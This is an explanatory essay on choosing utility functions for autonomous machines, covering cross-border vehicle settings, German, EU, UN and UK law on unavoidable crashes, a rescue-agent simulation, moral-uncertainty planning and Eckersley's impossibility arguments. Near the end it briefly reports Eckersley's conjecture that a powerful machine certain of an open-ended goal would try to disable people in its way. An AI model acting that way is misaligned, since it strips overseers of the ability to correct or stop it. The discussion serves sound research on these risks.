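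### Crossing a border

Different countries could still set different functions. As we saw, a country that counts a serious injury as 0.1 deaths and one that counts it as 0.2 can require opposite decisions in the same emergency. A driverless lorry that crosses from one country to the other can follow only one function at a time.

The lorry should generally adopt the local weights, because local people bear most of the risk. If every vehicle kept its home setting, pedestrians would face different functions depending on where each vehicle came from. Similarly, UN and EU rules already require automated driving systems to obey the traffic rules of the country they are driving in.

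Switching creates technical problems, because engineers have to test every version and a positioning error near the border could select the wrong one. The lorry should therefore change its settings only while it is parked or driving normally, never during an emergency. The manufacturer should also refuse some local settings, such as one that counted rural victims for less. At sea there may be no local public to defer to, and the law of the country where a ship is registered usually applies. That law gives the crew little protection if the owner can register the ship wherever the weights suit the owner best.

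### Limits in law

The law can narrow the choice of utility function without specifying one completely. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises several of them. Under these rules, a country should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, and the vehicles must put human life before animals and property.

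The commission's ninth rule, on unavoidable accidents, strictly prohibits distinctions by personal features such as age, gender or physical and mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. But it says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission explained that such programming could respect human dignity if it lowered every road user's risk equally before anybody knew who the victims would be. Francis and Karhu rely on a similar argument for their medical robot. The ninth rule adds that the people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In the plant's case, this requirement would count against waiting if the explosion would hurt neighbours who never go through the fire doors.

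Germany put part of this into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. If harm is unavoidable, an autonomous vehicle must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal features. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, notes that German guidelines and laws also require protection for third parties and vulnerable road users. The Act does not specify whether a vehicle may kill one person to save five, or whether "highest priority" means that no number of injuries can outweigh a small risk of death.

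The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban on weighing lives by personal features. They also forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside, which would rule out the egoistic settings of the ethical knob. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission went further. According to Koopman and Widen, it recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk than before, and that automated vehicles should help correct existing inequalities in risk.

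UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires them to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, but contains no scale for comparing victims. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, due for adoption in 2026, relies on manufacturers to show in a safety case that their systems are safe enough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets an overall standard by requiring ministers to write safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety overall. The Law Commission, in a 2022 report that led to the Act, also recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027.

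Vehicles can meet an overall standard and still produce unacceptable results, like Menon and Alexander's cars that always hit the smaller pedestrian. They can also meet it while driving badly. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that cut pedestrian deaths by 90% but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. They want separate requirements on risk transfer and negligent driving, so that success on one cannot make up for failure on another. None of these laws specifies how many injuries equal a death, or how to treat a death 20 years from now. They all apply only to vehicles, so the designer of an industrial plant has even less guidance.

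### Strict priorities and forbidden actions

Rules such as Germany's ban on weighing age are easy to program, because the designer can leave age out of the data. Forbidding an outcome, such as killing a bystander, is harder because almost every action has some chance of causing it.

Mbrice and colleagues add an optional penalty of 100 to the reward function of their "Kantian" car for swerving into a pedestrian, more than the car could gain in any other way. The penalty works as a ban if the car is certain to hit the pedestrian, but if the chance is 1%, the expected penalty is only 1, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because every action with any chance of killing somebody would then score minus infinity, and the controller could not rank those actions.

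A designer can instead set a maximum risk for each person, as Geisslinger and colleagues do in their planner. The effect of this limit depends on what counts as one action. Two steps that each have a 30% chance of killing the worker would each pass a 50% limit, but together they have a 51% chance of killing him. The designer therefore has to apply the limit to the whole plan, and also decide whether preventing a large enough disaster justifies an exception.

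*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared agents with and without such rules in 1,000 simulated rescues. Each took place on a grid of 400 squares with five victims and five hazardous areas. A user told the rescue vehicle to save one particular victim. The vehicle could carry two people at a time, and each victim had to be picked up within 45 units of time. For some agents, entering a hazardous square broke a rule. The table shows how often each agent saved the assigned victim when hazardous squares took no extra time to cross.

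| Agent | Behaviour | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Follows the order and ignores hazards and other victims | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Also picks up others if this raises its score | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Follows the order but avoids hazards | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Picks up others but avoids hazards | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | The same, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

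The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When crossing a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one, the dutiful agent saved the most people of all five agents. With these slower crossings, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim in only 72.6% of missions, compared with 81.3% for the deontic agent, because the amoral agent drove straight through the hazards and arrived too late.

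The rule against hazards therefore helped when hazards caused delays, because the amoral agent had failed to predict those delays, but it did harm otherwise. A planner that predicted delays could have avoided hazards only when crossing them would cause one.

The utilitarian agent's poor results are also weak evidence against consequentialist controllers. The agent gains 50 points for picking someone up and 100 for a completed rescue, and loses 100 for a death. But when it considers a detour, it scores only the situation just after the pick-up, so it doesn't predict that the assigned victim will die while it is away. A controller with a longer planning horizon would count that death and often reject the detour. The dutiful agent does well largely because its extra rule makes it look ahead.

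It may still be good to keep promises to particular people, because it is hard to rely on a rescue team that might abandon its assigned victim. A designer can include the value of that reliability in the utility function, or make keeping promises a rule and accept that the rule will sometimes lead to more deaths.

### Several moral theories at once

Designers who are unsure which moral theory is right could give the controller several, assign each a probability, and take the probability-weighted average of their scores. If a designer gives a 60% chance to an injury weight of 0.1 and a 40% chance to 0.266, the controller uses 0.166 and closes the doors, as it did after averaging people's views. Theories that do not use numbers, such as one that bans stealing, are difficult to average in this way.

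Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid a common scale. The people responsible for a machine can rank the theories or give several of them the same rank. The planner then uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection, which asks whether a decision would look defensible afterwards from the viewpoint of each possible outcome. An outcome of plan A raises an objection to an outcome of plan B if B's outcome does worse by some theory and B was also expected to do worse by that theory when the machine chose. A higher-ranked theory that prefers B can block the objection. The score of a plan $\pi$ is

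$$N(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\, n(h)$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of outcome $h$ and $n(h)$ is the number of objections to it. The planner takes the plan with the lowest score.

Kolker and colleagues tested this on a story about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die. When Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank, the planner chose to steal, with a score of 0.109. When Carla's interests ranked first, it had Hal wait at home. Adding an absolute ban on stealing at the same rank did not change the decision to steal, but it raised the score to 0.237. When the ban allowed stealing in return for compensation, Hal left as much money as he could, and the score was 0.147. Carla's interests also ranked lower in that run, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the compensation.

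The plant example shows an odd weakness in the method. Suppose one theory minimises total harm and an equally ranked one forbids any risk of a disaster with several deaths. If only deaths count, closing the doors scores 0.9, because the worker's death draws one objection, from the outcome in which everybody gets out. Waiting scores 0.2, because the explosion draws one objection from each of the two outcomes of closing the doors. Waiting has the lower score, so the controller waits. But if the designer splits the worker's survival into ten outcomes with slightly different minor burns, the explosion draws eleven objections. Waiting then scores 1.1 and closing the doors 1.0, so the controller closes them, although hardly anything has changed except the level of detail. Weighting each objection by the probability of the outcome that raises it would fix this.

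### The case against one exact function

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single exact utility function at all. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. One of them combines four claims that each seem reasonable:

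- Take a population of people with wonderful lives. Making them slightly happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make things worse.
- If enough people are added, sharing the welfare equally, at a level just above that of the added people, is at least as good.
- Making everybody in this equal population slightly happier is better.
- Some population of people with wonderful lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living.

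The first three claims imply, through a series of steps, that a huge population with very low welfare is better than the original one. The fourth implies that the original is at least as good. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four, so any utility function must violate at least one.

A fire-door controller has little influence over how many people will ever live, and Eckersley thinks crash dilemmas have received too much attention. He is more concerned with weapons, medical systems and sentencing tools. But weighing injuries against deaths creates the same kind of circle. As we saw with the American weights, five plausible steps lead to the conclusion that enough minor injuries are worse than a death. Many people also believe that no number of minor injuries is worse than a death, which can't be true if all five steps are.

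Eckersley proposes two ways to represent the resulting uncertainty. The machine can leave some comparisons open, and he proves that it must then leave at least two open, because the other comparisons would settle a single open one. Alternatively, the machine can give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the six judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/6 or more. For a circle of $n$ judgements, this minimum is $1/n$.

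Eckersley also answers several objections. One is that present machines make only small decisions, but he points out that public agencies and their software already make trade-offs of this kind. Another is that machines could learn the function from people, which does not help if the result is still a complete ranking. Others accept one of the uncomfortable conclusions, as Michael Huemer does when he defends the view that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a machine while there is so little agreement about it.

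The greatest difficulty is deciding what a machine should do when it is uncertain. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise ask a human. That suits a hospital planning next month's operations. In a fire, there may be nobody to ask in time, and if the machine does nothing, the doors stay in their starting position, which leaves the decision to whoever installed them.

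Using probabilities can also bring back cycles in the ranking. Suppose three theories are equally likely, and they rank three actions from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A has a two-thirds chance of being better than B, and so does B of being better than C, and C of being better than A. A controller that compared the actions in pairs might never settle on one. If it averaged the theories' scores instead, it would have an exact utility function again.

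Eckersley also conjectures, without proving it, that a powerful machine certain of an open-ended goal would almost always try to disable people who might get in its way, whereas an uncertain one would tolerate them unless they threatened a wide range of goals. This matters little for a controller that can only open and close doors, but it would matter much more for a machine with many possible actions.

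His argument is most useful at the design stage, where it supports testing a controller with every function a reasonable person might choose. If the plant explosion would injure ten people instead of thirty, waiting would count as 0.6 deaths at an injury weight of 0.1 and about 0.77 at a weight of 0.266. Both are below 0.9, so the two groups would agree to wait and the designer would not have to decide which was right. With thirty injuries the groups disagree, so someone has to choose a weight before the fire starts.
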